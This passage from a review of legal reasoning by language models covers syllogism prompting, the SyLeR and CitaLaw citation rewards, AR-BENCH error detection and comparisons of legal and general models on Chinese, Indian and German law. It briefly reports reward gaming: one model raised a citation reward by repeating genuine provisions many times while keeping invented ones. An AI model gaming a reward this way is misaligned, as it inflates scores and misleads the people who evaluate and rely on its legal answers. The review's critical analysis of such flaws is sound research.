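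The results also come from a single kind of dispute. Within it, cases with more parties and more claims, which are harder for human judges, were not consistently harder for the models. Qwen's product rose from 5.0 per cent on the simple cases to 8.3 on the complex ones, while Gemini's fell from 7.9 to 4.5.

### Making the model write a syllogism

One response to these weaknesses is to require the model to state its premises. *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (Jiang and Yang, 2023) does this through the instructions alone. It is a legal version of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In the same year, Deng, Pei and colleagues added a search for the major premise.

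A model that writes down a premise does not necessarily use it, though. Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction*, found that including similar cases and a list of possible answers in the prompt helped models predict judgments. They also found that a search system alone could do better than a language model given its results, because the weaker models made so little use of them.

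Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models*, train a model to write syllogisms for legal questions rather than criminal judgments. For each question, their framework, SyLeR, finds one statute and three cases linked to it. GPT-4o then receives the question, this material and the correct answer, and writes ten different syllogisms that lead to that answer. SyLeR trains Qwen2-7B first on these examples and then by reinforcement learning.

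The reward is 0 if the answer does not have the three-part form. Otherwise it is

R = ½ sim(major premise, statute) + ½ average sim(major premise, cases) + sim(minor premise, question) + overlap(conclusion, correct answer)

where "sim" is the similarity in meaning between two texts, and "overlap" is based on the words they share. Each term compares one part of the syllogism with something outside it. No term compares the conclusion with the premises.

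Suppose that, in the case of the borrowed phone, a model writes that fraud requires the victim to give up property because of a trick, that the woman lent the phone for a single call, and that the man is therefore guilty of fraud. The argument is invalid, because the second premise shows that a condition in the first was not met. Both premises would still score high under SyLeR's reward. The conclusion would lose some marks if the correct answer was theft, but only for differing from that answer, not for failing to follow from the premises.

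Zhang and colleagues used 100 training questions and 500 test questions from each of two sources, the bar examination and members of the public. On the examination questions, SyLeR scored 29.6 on ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording, compared with 27.5 when they rewarded only the conclusion and 27.2 without practice. On the public's questions, the scores were 21.1, 19.8 and 19.0. Rewarding the premises therefore accounts for most of the gain from practice, although ROUGE-L does not measure legal correctness.

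In a separate evaluation, people rated the answers from 1 to 5.

| Training method | Correctness | Logic | Explanation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 4.18 | 3.76 | 3.37 | 3.69 |
| With chain-of-thought examples | 4.41 | 4.26 | 4.12 | 4.23 |
| SyLeR | 4.65 | 4.59 | 4.66 | 4.72 |

SyLeR has the highest rating in every column, including logic, so the syllogistic form may well have improved the reasoning. But a syllogism also makes answers more convincing, even wrong ones, and SyLeR's gain over the simplest method was 1.03 points in trust and only 0.47 in correctness.

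### Whether a citation supports the answer

The same research group approached the problem through citations in *CitaLaw* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). They took questions from the public and from the bar examination, and collected about 50,000 statutory provisions and a larger set of cases as sources for the answers. After a model answers, a program attaches the retrieved article to the sentence in the answer that resembles it most. A second model, DISC-LawLLM, then judges whether the article supports that sentence.

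On the public's questions, Llama3-8B scored 86.7 out of 100 for citations when it had read the article before answering, and 67.4 when it answered from memory and the program added the article afterwards. Qwen2-7B scored 77.6 and 72.4, respectively. An article can therefore support an answer fairly well even when the model didn't use it to produce the answer, so a good citation is weak evidence of how the model reached its result.

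The check is still useful, because a reader needs to know whether the law supports the answer, regardless of how the model reached it. But it covers only one of the syllogism's two premises, the law, and leaves out the facts. In one of CitaLaw's examples, a student asks whether a school may make its own internship compulsory and refuse to let students find one themselves. The answer says this is unlawful and cites an article on the rights of students. The article doesn't mention this school, so the conclusion follows only from the article and the facts together. A strict checker would have to reject the answer, and a lenient one might accept it without checking the facts.

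CitaLaw handles the facts separately, comparing an answer with the reference answer on the circumstances, the unlawful acts and the legal decision. When Llama3 was given the article, its score rose from 68.2 to 77.3 for acts and from 66.9 to 75.0 for decisions, but fell from 73.1 to 67.3 for circumstances. Qwen2's scores moved in the same directions. One possible reason is that a model given a statute writes more about the rule and less about the person who asked.

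### Finding the error in a finished judgment

An appeal court starts from a result and asks whether it was justified. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AR-BENCH*, turned this into a test with 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, each with one defendant. They left some unchanged and put errors into others:

- a wrong charge, or a missing one
- a prison term outside the legal range, or one that ignores a sentencing factor
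- a fine outside a fixed range, or outside a range that depends on the amount of money involved

The model has to detect any error in the judgment, classify it as an error in the charge, the prison term or the fine, and correct it.

| Model | Finds errors: accuracy (%) | Classifies them (%) | Corrects them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3 | 93.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0 | 94.8 | 74.1 |
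| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 87.5 | 91.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8 | 71.1 | 55.7 |

All these models are from 2025. The best detect that something is wrong in more than 90% of cases and can correct about three-quarters of errors. They are good at replacing a wrong charge but have difficulty adding a missing one. They are weakest on fines, especially where the limit is a multiple of the amount involved. A fine outside such a limit clearly breaks a rule, and finding the error takes one multiplication once the model has identified the right amount.

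Li and colleagues also varied what Qwen3-Max could read. The scores for classifying errors suggest that nearly all the errors in this experiment were of one type.

| Material in addition to the facts and the judgment | Finds errors (%) | Corrects them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 86.3 |
| The correct reasoning | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| The correct reasoning and the text of the articles | 95.8 | 97.3 |
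| Reasoning altered to match the error | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Altered reasoning and the wrongly cited articles | 92.8 | 94.1 |

When Qwen3-Max sees the correct reasoning, it mostly has to notice that the reasoning and the ruling disagree, and it does this almost perfectly. Without any reasoning, it has to work out the right result from the facts, and it makes nearly three times as many mistakes in finding errors. Adding the text of the articles lowered accuracy by one or two points in both settings. Surprisingly, the model did better with false reasoning than with none. The false reasoning may give it a second place to notice a conflict with the facts, or the editing may have left traces that a real error would not.

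On a sample of 150 cases, people had a macro-F1 of 70.1 for corrections, against 53.8 for Qwen3-Max. For finding errors, people scored 49.5 and the model 48.5. These scores could be close to the maximum rather than a sign of guessing, because macro-F1 cannot go above 50 if every judgment in the sample contains an error and the score for the other class is therefore 0. In that case, people found about 98 per cent of the errors and the model about 94 per cent.

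### Facts that should not matter

If a model reasons from the rule, its answer should change when a legally relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. Earlier charge models failed the first half of this test when they kept their verdicts after researchers deleted every sentence about one element of the crime.

For the second half, *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, by Xie, He and colleagues, used public opinion. They took 10,000 Chinese labour judgments from 2019 to 2021, mostly about unpaid wages, and removed the court's reasoning, its ruling and personal details such as names and genders. Five models then worked out what the employer should pay. In a second round, the models received figures drawn from more than 300,000 comments on Douyin, a video platform. These gave the number of comments on each topic, such as workers' income, along with the share that were negative,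 the level of engagement and the average number of replies.

| Model | Average deviation from the court's award | With public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| farui-plus (a legal model) | +85% | +287% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | +126% | +146% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +82% | +165% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +52% | +78% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | +40% | +48% |

All five models were too generous from the start and became more so when shown public opinion figures, though DeepSeek V2.5 changed least. Xie and colleagues conclude that public sentiment distorts the models' decisions, but their design cannot fully establish this. The opinion figures replaced the judicial context in the original prompt, which included an instruction to decide strictly by labour law. The models may have become more generous because they lost that context, or because they reacted to large numbers of any kind. A control group with, say, rainfall figures could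 have tested the second possibility.

The averages are also fragile, because each deviation is a percentage of the court's award and a few cases with tiny awards can dominate the average. For farui-plus, the average deviation rose from 37 per cent to 1,568 per cent in cases of unskilled workers but fell from 416 per cent to 66 per cent in cases of service and sales workers. The models are small or date from 2024, so the study does not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would respond.

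The more troubling version of this test changes who the defendant is. Xie and colleagues cite *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which measured the fairness of language models using labels for factors outside the law, and report that this line of work has found significant deficiencies. The tester has to choose the attributes carefully, because some are legally relevant. In China, a defendant's age matters if he was under 18 at the time of the crime, while his job usually does not. A prison term that changes with the job alone cannot have followed from the rule and the facts the rule mentions.

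### If judges do not reason this way either

A critic could say that these tests hold models to a standard that courts do not meet. The American lawyer Jerome Frank, later a federal judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges mostly work backwards from a result they have already reached. Irrelevant facts also affect judges. Xie and colleagues cite research finding that strong public opinion can lead judges, particularly in lower courts, to rule more harshly. On this view, a model that picks the result first and finds the articles afterwards works much as a judge does.

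The reply follows from Wróblewski's account, in which the syllogism is a way to justify a decision. A judge may start from a hunch, but must then write a judgment in which the rule and the facts support it, and must drop the hunch if no such judgment is possible. The results from AR-BENCH give this some practical support, since a reviewer given the correct reasons caught more errors than one without them.

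The reply works as well for a model as for a judge when we consider a single decision, but less well when we consider the next one. A judge who has written that a lookout is an accomplice has some reason to decide the next such case the same way, and an appeal court can hold the judge to it. A model's written reasons create no such commitment. If the model wrote them to fit a result it had reached by other means, they are a poor guide to what it will do when one fact changes, and the only way to find out is to change the fact and run the model again.

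Zhang and colleagues, who built SyLeR, point out that several valid syllogisms can lead to the same conclusion, so a test that compares a model's reasons with one court's will mark down some good reasons.

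## What training on legal text adds to a general model

GPT-4 beat all seven legal models in *LAiW*, but it is also much larger than they are, so its lead does not show what the legal training did. Measuring that requires comparing a legal model with its base model.

In 2023 the case for legal training looked strong. *Large Language Models are legal but they are not* (Jayakumar, Farooqui and Farooqui, 2023) tested ChatGPT and two large open models on sorting contract clauses by subject. The general models usually found the right subject, but their micro-F1 was up to 19.2 per cent lower than that of smaller models with legal training, and their macro-F1 up to 26.8 per cent lower.

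### Three kinds of further training

**Continued pretraining** resumes the task that a language model learns first, which is to predict the next word of a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log p(next word | all the words before it)

A general model trained on legal text learns legal vocabulary, the wording of statutes and the usual course of a judgment. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)*, trained Baichuan-7B this way on 200 gigabytes of text, a fifth of which was Chinese legal material such as statutes, court rulings, contracts and academic papers.

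The other four fifths was general text, which protects the model's existing skills. A model trained only on legal text can lose some of them, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues report that many legal models are trained on a mix of general and legal text for this reason.

Fine-tuning uses questions with example answers. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 of them, 30,000 of which were legal. Only 500 asked for the charge and 500 for the article, while 7,000 asked for legal advice. For the charge questions, they gave ChatGPT the facts and the court's charge, and had it write an answer that summarised the case, listed the provisions and named the crime. A model trained on such answers learns the form of a good answer very quickly, but it also copies any mistakes in them. After the Civil Code came into force, Wu and colleagues used a dictionary to replace outdated legal terms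 in the answers, but this does not correct answers where the rule itself had changed.

Yang and colleagues also trained LegalEvolver with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each answer. Developers can therefore use it to reward qualities that are hard to teach by example, such as citing only provisions that exist. But the model may find an easier way to earn the reward.

Hu and colleagues took a version of Qwen3-8B that they had already fine-tuned and added a reward equal to the share of citations in the model's reasoning that matched real provisions. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this share rose from 0.54 to 0.93, but the model's score for citing the same provisions as the court rose only from 0.667 to 0.669. The number of citations per answer grew from 3.2 to 12.5 because the model was repeating genuine provisions. An answer with one real and one invented citation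 gets a reward of 0.5, and citing the real provision nine times raises the reward to 0.9 without removing the invented one.

### Six legal models and their base models

Dai and colleagues tested seven legal models, along with the base models of all but HanFei. The table gives the total *LAiW* scores, first for plain questions and then for questions with worked examples.

| Base model | Legal model | Plain questions: base | Plain questions: legal | With examples: base | With examples: legal |
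|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | Fuzi-Mingcha | 47.0 | 40.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| ChatGLM-6B | LexiLaw | 47.0 | 31.3 | 28.6 | 26.7 |
| Ziya-LLaMA-13B | ChatLaw | 45.8 | 25.8 | 41.7 | 40.2 |
| Baichuan-7B | WisdomInterrogatory | 22.5 | 18.8 | 32.8 | 38.5 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-7B | LaWGPT | 24.9 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 26.2 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-13B | Lawyer-LLaMA | 25.0 | 29.3 | 33.6 | 43.6 |

On plain questions, all six legal models except Lawyer-LLaMA scored below their base models. All six did worse on the inference level, which includes charges and prison terms. Four improved on the application level, where the model writes or copies out text.

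The losses were largest where the base model could already follow instructions. ChatGLM and Ziya-LLaMA had been fine-tuned before the legal developers began, and the three legal models made from them lost between 6 and 20 points. Baichuan-7B and the two Chinese-LLaMA models had mainly learned to continue a text, so the legal fine-tuning also taught them to answer questions. Two of their legal versions lost 4 and 2 points, and the third gained 4. The second round of fine-tuning probably overwrote some of what ChatGLM and Ziya-LLaMA had learned in the first.

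ChatLaw scored exactly 0 both for writing a court's reasoning and for giving legal advice, which means its answers shared no words with the reference texts. It probably returned blank or unusable answers.

The results with worked examples support this explanation. With those examples, three legal models beat their base models by 3 to 10 points, and ChatLaw came within 2 points of Ziya-LLaMA. The two rows for ChatGLM are unreliable because they were likely mixed up with Fuzi-Mingcha's results. For the remaining models, legal training seems to have added some ability that poor instruction-following had hidden.

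### Whether more pretraining is the answer

Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone cannot teach a model the legal syllogism and that pretraining on legal text may be necessary. They note that HanFei and Fuzi-Mingcha, two of the better legal models, relied more on pretraining, and that GPT-4 and ChatGPT learned from enormous amounts of general text.

Their own results give this only weak support. They list four legal models with extra pretraining, and two of these, WisdomInterrogatory and LaWGPT, took the bottom two places among the seven on plain questions. Fuzi-Mingcha owes much of its position to its strong base model, and it still scored below that model. GPT-4 differs from the others in size and in nearly everything else, so its success cannot show what legal pretraining would do for a model with 7 billion parameters.

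The average change favours pretraining. The three pretrained models with a known base lost 4 points on average, while the three that had only fine-tuning lost 10. Without ChatLaw and its zero scores, however, the fine-tuned models' average loss shrinks to 6 points, and only two of them are left to compare with the three pretrained models.

A proper test trains the same base model with and without the pretraining. Wu and colleagues did this with Baichuan and had people rate the results from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The published scores convert to these average ratings:

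| Task | Cases | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a judgment | 50 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Answering questions about articles | 50 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning to a decision | 40 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The differences are large and all in the same direction, so pretraining probably helped. But the samples are small, and WisdomInterrogatory also includes a system that searches a legal library. Wu and colleagues do not say whether they switched it off for these tests. Even with pretraining, the model's legal decisions scored below the midpoint of the scale.

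Wu and colleagues also cite their model's lead over Baichuan2-Chat as proof that pretraining works. That comparison is weaker because Baichuan2 is newer than the model they started from. Baichuan2-Chat also gave no clear answer to many questions and scored 0 on charges.

### Where legal models came first

*Specialized or general AI?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two legal and six general models on eleven legal tasks. GPT-4 did best on more tasks than any other model, but the legal models did best at finding the article and naming the charge. The questions for those two tasks came from CAIL2018 and were limited to cases with a single charge.

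| Model | Kind | Articles (F1) | Charges (accuracy) | Charges, with a worked example of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzi-Mingcha | Legal | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Baichuan2-7B | General | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| WisdomInterrogatory | Legal | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT | General | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| InternLM2 | General | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | General | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
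| Qwen | General | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GLM2-6B | General | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

When asked directly to name the charge, Fuzi-Mingcha scored 0.83, only three points more than Baichuan2-7B, a general model of similar size. When the question included an example of step-by-step reasoning, Fuzi-Mingcha fell to second from last and GPT-4 rose to joint first. No model reached 0.83 in that second test, though, so asking a legal model directly was still the most accurate method that Guo and colleagues tried.

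Part of that result may come from memory, because Fuzi-Mingcha was trained on a large collection of judgments and CAIL2018 consists of judgments that have been public for years. WisdomInterrogatory's lead on articles could have the same cause. Both legal models did poorly at finding facts. When extracting the people and objects in a case file, the relations between them and the events, neither scored above 0.16, while GPT-4 scored between 0.48 and 0.62.

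The study does not measure the effect of legal training directly, because it uses Baichuan2 and GLM2, the successors of the two actual base models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a legal model's performance depends heavily on its base model.

The choice of test matters as much, as the results for WisdomInterrogatory show.

| Test | Articles | Charges | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
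| *LAiW* | 0.4 | 2.3 | Choose among three answers in a required form |
| The makers' own test | 35 | 31 | Answer from the facts (accuracy) |
| Guo and colleagues | 68 | 69 | Answer from the facts, with one charge per case |
| LawBench | 32.8 | 35.1 | Name the article or the charge (F1) |
| ChJGBench | 15.8 | 43.6 | Write the reasoning and ruling of a judgment |

Hu and colleagues report the LawBench and ChJGBench figures, and the testers may have used different releases of the model. Even so, any one of these rows alone would give a very wrong idea of the model. *LAiW* should be the easiest of the five, but the model mostly failed to answer it in the required form.

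### Training on 2.7 million cases

The legal models in these comparisons date from 2023. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a new attempt to train legal models, starting from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two general models of similar size. Their training data for Chinese law consists of 2,734,100 questions and answers from judicial documents, about 60 per cent of them on civil cases. Each comes with a chain of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

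DeepSeek-R1 receives the court's answer along with the question, so it works backwards from a known result. To filter out bad reasoning, Hu and colleagues give the question and the reasoning, without the answer, to the model they are about to train. They keep the example only if that model reaches the court's answer within a fixed number of attempts. Reasoning with a faulty step can still pass this filter if it leads to the right answer.

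**The first stage** is a modified form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every word, or more exactly every token (a word or part of one), the same weight. The reasoning averages 3,922 tokens and the answer 902, so the answer accounts for less than a fifth of what the model is trying to get right. Hu and colleagues average the errors separately and combine them:

loss = λ × (average error per token of reasoning) + (1 − λ) × (average error per token of answer)

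With λ at 0.5, the answer counts as much as the reasoning, however short it is.

**The second stage** is reinforcement learning. One set of rewards matches the measures used in the final tests and is always active. Six further rewards take turns:

1. a correct layout
2. a correct data format
3. correctly written citations
4. a formal and neutral style
5. provisions that really exist
6. provisions that support the conclusion

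The researchers check the model on held-out cases every 100 training steps. If the best score has improved by less than 0.0005 over the last four checks, they drop the current reward, restore the best earlier version of the model and move on to the next reward. In the experiment on repeated citations, this schedule kept the number of citations per answer at 4.3 and raised the score for provisions to 0.681.

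SyLeR's reward never compared the conclusion with the premises. The sixth reward addresses this by having another model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, judge whether the cited law supports the conclusion. Gemini does not check whether the facts meet the conditions of that law.

| Model | ChJGBench: overall | ChJGBench: provisions | LawBench: articles | LawBench: charges | LawBench: prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
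| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.337 | 0.099 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after both stages | 0.645 | 0.437 | 0.771 | 0.288 | 0.862 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.641 | 0.315 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3-8B after both stages | 0.779 | 0.689 | 0.848 | 0.666 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.714 | 0.461 | 0.865 | 0.607 | 0.857 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.747 | 0.644 | 0.779 | 0.637 | 0.822 |
| DISC-LawLLM (legal) | 0.448 | 0.181 | 0.054 | 0.127 | 0.670 |
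| WisdomInterrogatory (legal) | 0.373 | 0.158 | 0.328 | 0.351 | 0.804 |

The trained Qwen3-8B has the best overall and provisions scores on ChJGBench, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on both. On LawBench, it ranks first for charges and second for articles, behind Qwen3-235B, a general model with about thirty times as many parameters.

Slightly more than half of the improvement on ChJGBench comes from better citation of legal provisions. The overall score averages the results for criminal, civil and administrative cases, and the score for provisions counts in all three. Its total weight is about 0.19, so its rise from 0.315 to 0.689 contributes 0.072 of the total gain of 0.138. The score for predicted prison terms rose much less, from 0.727 to 0.766, and the trained model is behind both Gemini and Qwen3-235B on this measure. We would expect this pattern if training on judgments mainly teaches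 a model which provisions courts cite for which facts.

A case about illegal petrol sales shows the benefit of training on legal text. The defendant and his partners sold petrol from a truck without a licence, and he later surrendered and confessed. The court convicted him of illegal business operations, sentenced him to eight months in prison with a year's probation, and fined him 20,000 yuan. DeepSeek-R1 and the original Qwen3-8B named the right crime but proposed 18 and 12 months in prison, respectively, without probation. The trained model proposed six months with a year's probation and the correct fine. It cited Articles 72 and 73 on probation but left out Article 76, which the court also cited. Hu and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model does this well.

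### How independent the tests are

ChJGBench and the trained model have the same lead author and the same two corresponding authors, and the corresponding authors also worked on WisdomInterrogatory. The researchers state that the training, development and test cases do not overlap. But the training documents and the test judgments are the same kind of text, and the researchers chose the main rewards to match the measures used in testing. A general model has to write its judgment without that training.

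LawBench is the more independent check because it comes from a different group. On LawBench, the training raised Qwen3-8B's score for articles by 0.056, compared with 0.374 for provisions on ChJGBench. The two tasks differ, and Qwen3-8B had less room to improve on LawBench because it started at 0.792. The LawBench gain is still the better estimate for a user whose task does not resemble the training data.

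On LawBench, Llama-3.1-8B's score for articles rose from 0.057 to 0.771, but its score for charges rose only from 0.223 to 0.288. This is odd, because the article usually determines the charge. On ChJGBench, its score for charges rose from 0.221 to 0.893. The general models show a similar gap in charge scores between the two tests.

### Which stage did the work

Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with parts of the method left out. The figures are overall scores on ChJGBench.

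| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.641 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.674 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning only | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuning with equal weight for reasoning and answer | 0.767 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the main rewards only | 0.768 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with all the rewards in turn | 0.779 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the 2.7 million examples accounts for 72 per cent of the total gain, the new weighting for 19 per cent and reinforcement learning for 9 per cent. Most of the improvement in LegalEvolver, the search agent, also came from fine-tuning on decided cases.

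The result contradicts the view that fine-tuning teaches only style. Dai and colleagues saw legal models get worse after fine-tuning, but those models had far fewer training examples. WisdomInterrogatory had 30,000 legal examples, only 1,500 of which asked for an article, a charge or a judgment. Hu and colleagues used about ninety times as many legal examples, with the reasoning written out.

They do not include extra pretraining, so their experiment cannot show whether it would have helped further.

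### Pretraining tested at three sizes

In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of pretraining on models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They started from the Qwen3 base models, which had not been fine-tuned, and compared the results with the official, fully trained Qwen3 models.

Li and colleagues pretrain on about 100 billion tokens, 60 per cent of them legal. The main difficulty is forgetting. A model has to make large adjustments to learn much from new text, and when the text is unfamiliar, these can destroy older skills. In a preliminary experiment, training a small model only on the least familiar legal texts caused lasting damage, which they measured by its predictions on Chinese Wikipedia.

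They therefore sort the texts by perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, and begin with the familiar ones. The share of familiar text at any moment is

share = 0.2 × E / (0.2 × E + 0.8), where E = e^(5 × (1 − α))

and α is the current size of the adjustments as a fraction of their maximum. At the start α is 0 and 97 per cent of the text is familiar. When α reaches one half the share is 75 per cent, and at full size it settles at 20 per cent.

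Fine-tuning on 500,000 examples came next, followed by reinforcement learning on five kinds of task, from reciting statutes to drafting legal documents. For sentencing, an answer earns the reward if it is within 10 per cent of the court's term, so 18 to 22 months would count as correct if the court imposed 20.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on JEC-QA, a set of questions from the Chinese bar examination.

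| Version | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official Qwen3 | 28.1 | 39.6 | 44.6 |
| Legal fine-tuning only | 26.3 | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 39.8 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
| All three stages | 41.2 | 55.7 | 62.4 |

How much each training stage adds depends on the size of the model. With fine-tuning alone, the smallest model scored below the official version, and it needed pretraining to get ahead. For the largest, fine-tuning alone added 8 points, pretraining 4 and reinforcement learning 6. Dai and colleagues were therefore right that pretraining helps, but wrong that a model cannot improve without it.

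The complete 8-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-5, which scored 59.4, but not Kimi-K2-thinking, which scored 65.3. On LexEval, a broader test of legal skills, its score rose from 60.1 to 71.2, slightly below GPT-5's 71.8. *LegalOne* and LexEval have the same lead author, and both LexEval and JEC-QA were public before the training began. Li and colleagues left earlier legal models out of the comparison because they consider those models too far behind the leading general ones.

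Adding legal pretraining lowered the smallest model's score on school mathematics problems from 62.6 with fine-tuning alone to 49.0, and reinforcement learning hardly changed that. The largest model kept its score of about 84 and ended at 85.9. Li and colleagues do not give the official Qwen3 scores on these problems, so the table shows how the training stages differ but not how much general ability the models lost overall. A legal model that is bad at arithmetic would struggle with fines that depend on the amount stolen.

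### Better answers without more use of the law

A legal model can improve on a test without using the statute it is given. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) tested models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on questions about the law of Bangladesh, in English and Bangla. The two smaller models gained little from retrieved law until they were fine-tuned on questions that included it, after which retrieval added about 8 points. The largest gained 6.6 points from retrieval without any legal training. Fine-tuning improved its answers in Bangla but worsened those in English, with no gain in overall accuracy.

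In a later paper with the same main title, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning makes models rely more on the provision they receive. They trained each of six small models three times and tested them on 150 questions that always included the governing provision. Fine-tuning can raise accuracy on legal questions, but they found no increase in the models' reliance on the provision. A model may have learned the usual answers to this kind of question, and would then keep giving them after the provision was amended.

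No comparable test exists for the Chinese models. A researcher could run one by giving the trained Qwen3-8B an altered version of Article 264 and checking whether its conclusion follows the new wording. Similar questions apply to German and Korean legal models.

### Base model, size, data and test

The newer results make it possible to estimate separately how much each of these contributes.

After legal training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.645 on ChJGBench, about the same as Qwen3-8B without it (0.641). The trained Llama was better at citing provisions and worse at naming charges. Choosing the stronger base model raised the score about as much as training on 2.7 million cases. Weaker base models also explain why the legal models of 2023 now score so poorly. DISC-LawLLM and WisdomInterrogatory, both built on general models of that year, score far below Qwen3-8B without legal training.

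Going from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-235B adds 0.073 on ChJGBench, about half of what legal training adds to the smaller model. On LawBench's article task, the larger model adds 0.073 and legal training adds 0.056. A small legal model can thus replace a much larger general one for some tasks, which matters to a court that wants to run the model on its own computers. Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to train a larger model in the same way.

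Training on legal text helps most when the training examples resemble the test, as they do for identifying provisions on ChJGBench. It helps only a little with predicting prison terms, which depend on more than the facts and the articles.

WisdomInterrogatory's article scores range from 0.4 to 68, and rewording the question reversed the order of Fuzi-Mingcha and GPT-4.

A buyer therefore learns little from the word "legal" in a model's name. The maker should be able to show how the model compares with its base model, and with the general models on sale at the time, on the same questions. The newest general models in Hu and colleagues' comparisons came out in late 2025, so their results do not show that an 8-billion-parameter legal model would beat the strongest general models of late 2026.

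The best result is also some way from what a lawyer could file unchecked. A score of 0.689 for provisions means that if the court cited five and the model named five, three or four would typically match, and the model's output does not show which ones are wrong.

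## Evidence from other legal systems

Most of the results so far come from Chinese criminal law, where the major premise is a numbered article. Indian criminal law and German civil law also consist largely of numbered provisions, so researchers can set models nearly the same task. In the United States and Australia, many rules exist only in earlier judgments, so a lawyer has to find the right judgment and work out what it decided. Models that work from memory do far worse at that.

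### Seven sections of the Indian Penal Code

In *PROSLEX*, Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,623 judgments of India's Supreme Court. Two law postgraduates read the facts of each case, recorded which sections of the Penal Code applied, and highlighted the passages that made them apply, 7,450 in all. A senior law teacher settled their disagreements, which arose in about 37 per cent of cases. The annotators chose only cases in which the court had upheld the section.

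The model has to choose among seven sections, and the question describes each one. They cover rioting, destroying evidence, murder, rape, cheating, cruelty to a married woman and criminal intimidation. More than one can apply to a case.

| Model | How it worked | Published macro-F1 | Average of the seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| InLegalBERT | Trained on the cases | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| LegalBERT | Trained on the cases | 0.80 | 0.76 |
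| BERT | Trained on the cases | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | Saw worked examples | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 | Explained its choice | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Explained its choice | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Explained its choice | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | Saw only the descriptions | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Several of the published macro-F1 figures differ from the plain average of the seven section scores, so the table gives both. The classifiers stay ahead of the language models on both measures. The best classifier leads the best language model by seven points on the published figures and by four on the plain average, where DeepSeek also moves ahead of GPT-4. None of the language models in the Indian test is newer than 2025.

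Training on legal text improved the classifiers. LegalBERT, which was trained on European and American documents, scores about 13 points higher than BERT. InLegalBERT, which was also trained on Indian documents, scores only two or three points higher than LegalBERT.

Adhikary and colleagues also tried a method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and drops the weak ones. It scored between 0.13 and 0.21. A program that named all seven sections in every case would score about 0.25, so the method probably failed for some reason other than bad legal reasoning.

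Legal experts then rated 49 explanations from each model on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-4 averaged 3.91, with full marks for 47 of the 49. The scale measures only whether an explanation supports the section the model chose. In one case GPT-4 correctly chose rioting but pointed to a scuffle at a hospital. The annotators had marked a different passage, in which a man led a group that assaulted a doctor and threatened the staff. A scuffle alone does not meet the conditions for rioting, so GPT-4's minor premise was wrong.

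Some of the ratings look unreliable. Among the published examples, a claim for extra compensation under a land law received a 4 as a reason for applying the section on destroying evidence, while handing over part of a victim's head received a 0 for the same section. Someone may have swapped the two rows.

India replaced its Penal Code on 1 July 2024, and murder moved from section 302 to section 103 of the new code. A model that learned from judgments under the old code would therefore cite the wrong section for a murder committed today. Amendments cause the same problem in China.

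### Fine-tuning on German statutes

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models on German law without paying lawyers to write examples. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, they had a language model write questions and answers from the text of the Civil Code, the Criminal Code, the Social Code and the constitution.

The simple way used one instruction for every passage. Section 857 of the Civil Code provides that possession passes to the heir, and the resulting question was merely which provision governs this. The more careful way asked for four levels of difficulty:

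1. what the section provides
2. the same point as a client would raise it, without naming the section
3. a short story, such as an acquaintance who takes valuables from a dead tenant's flat before the heir arrives
4. a problem that needs two or more sections

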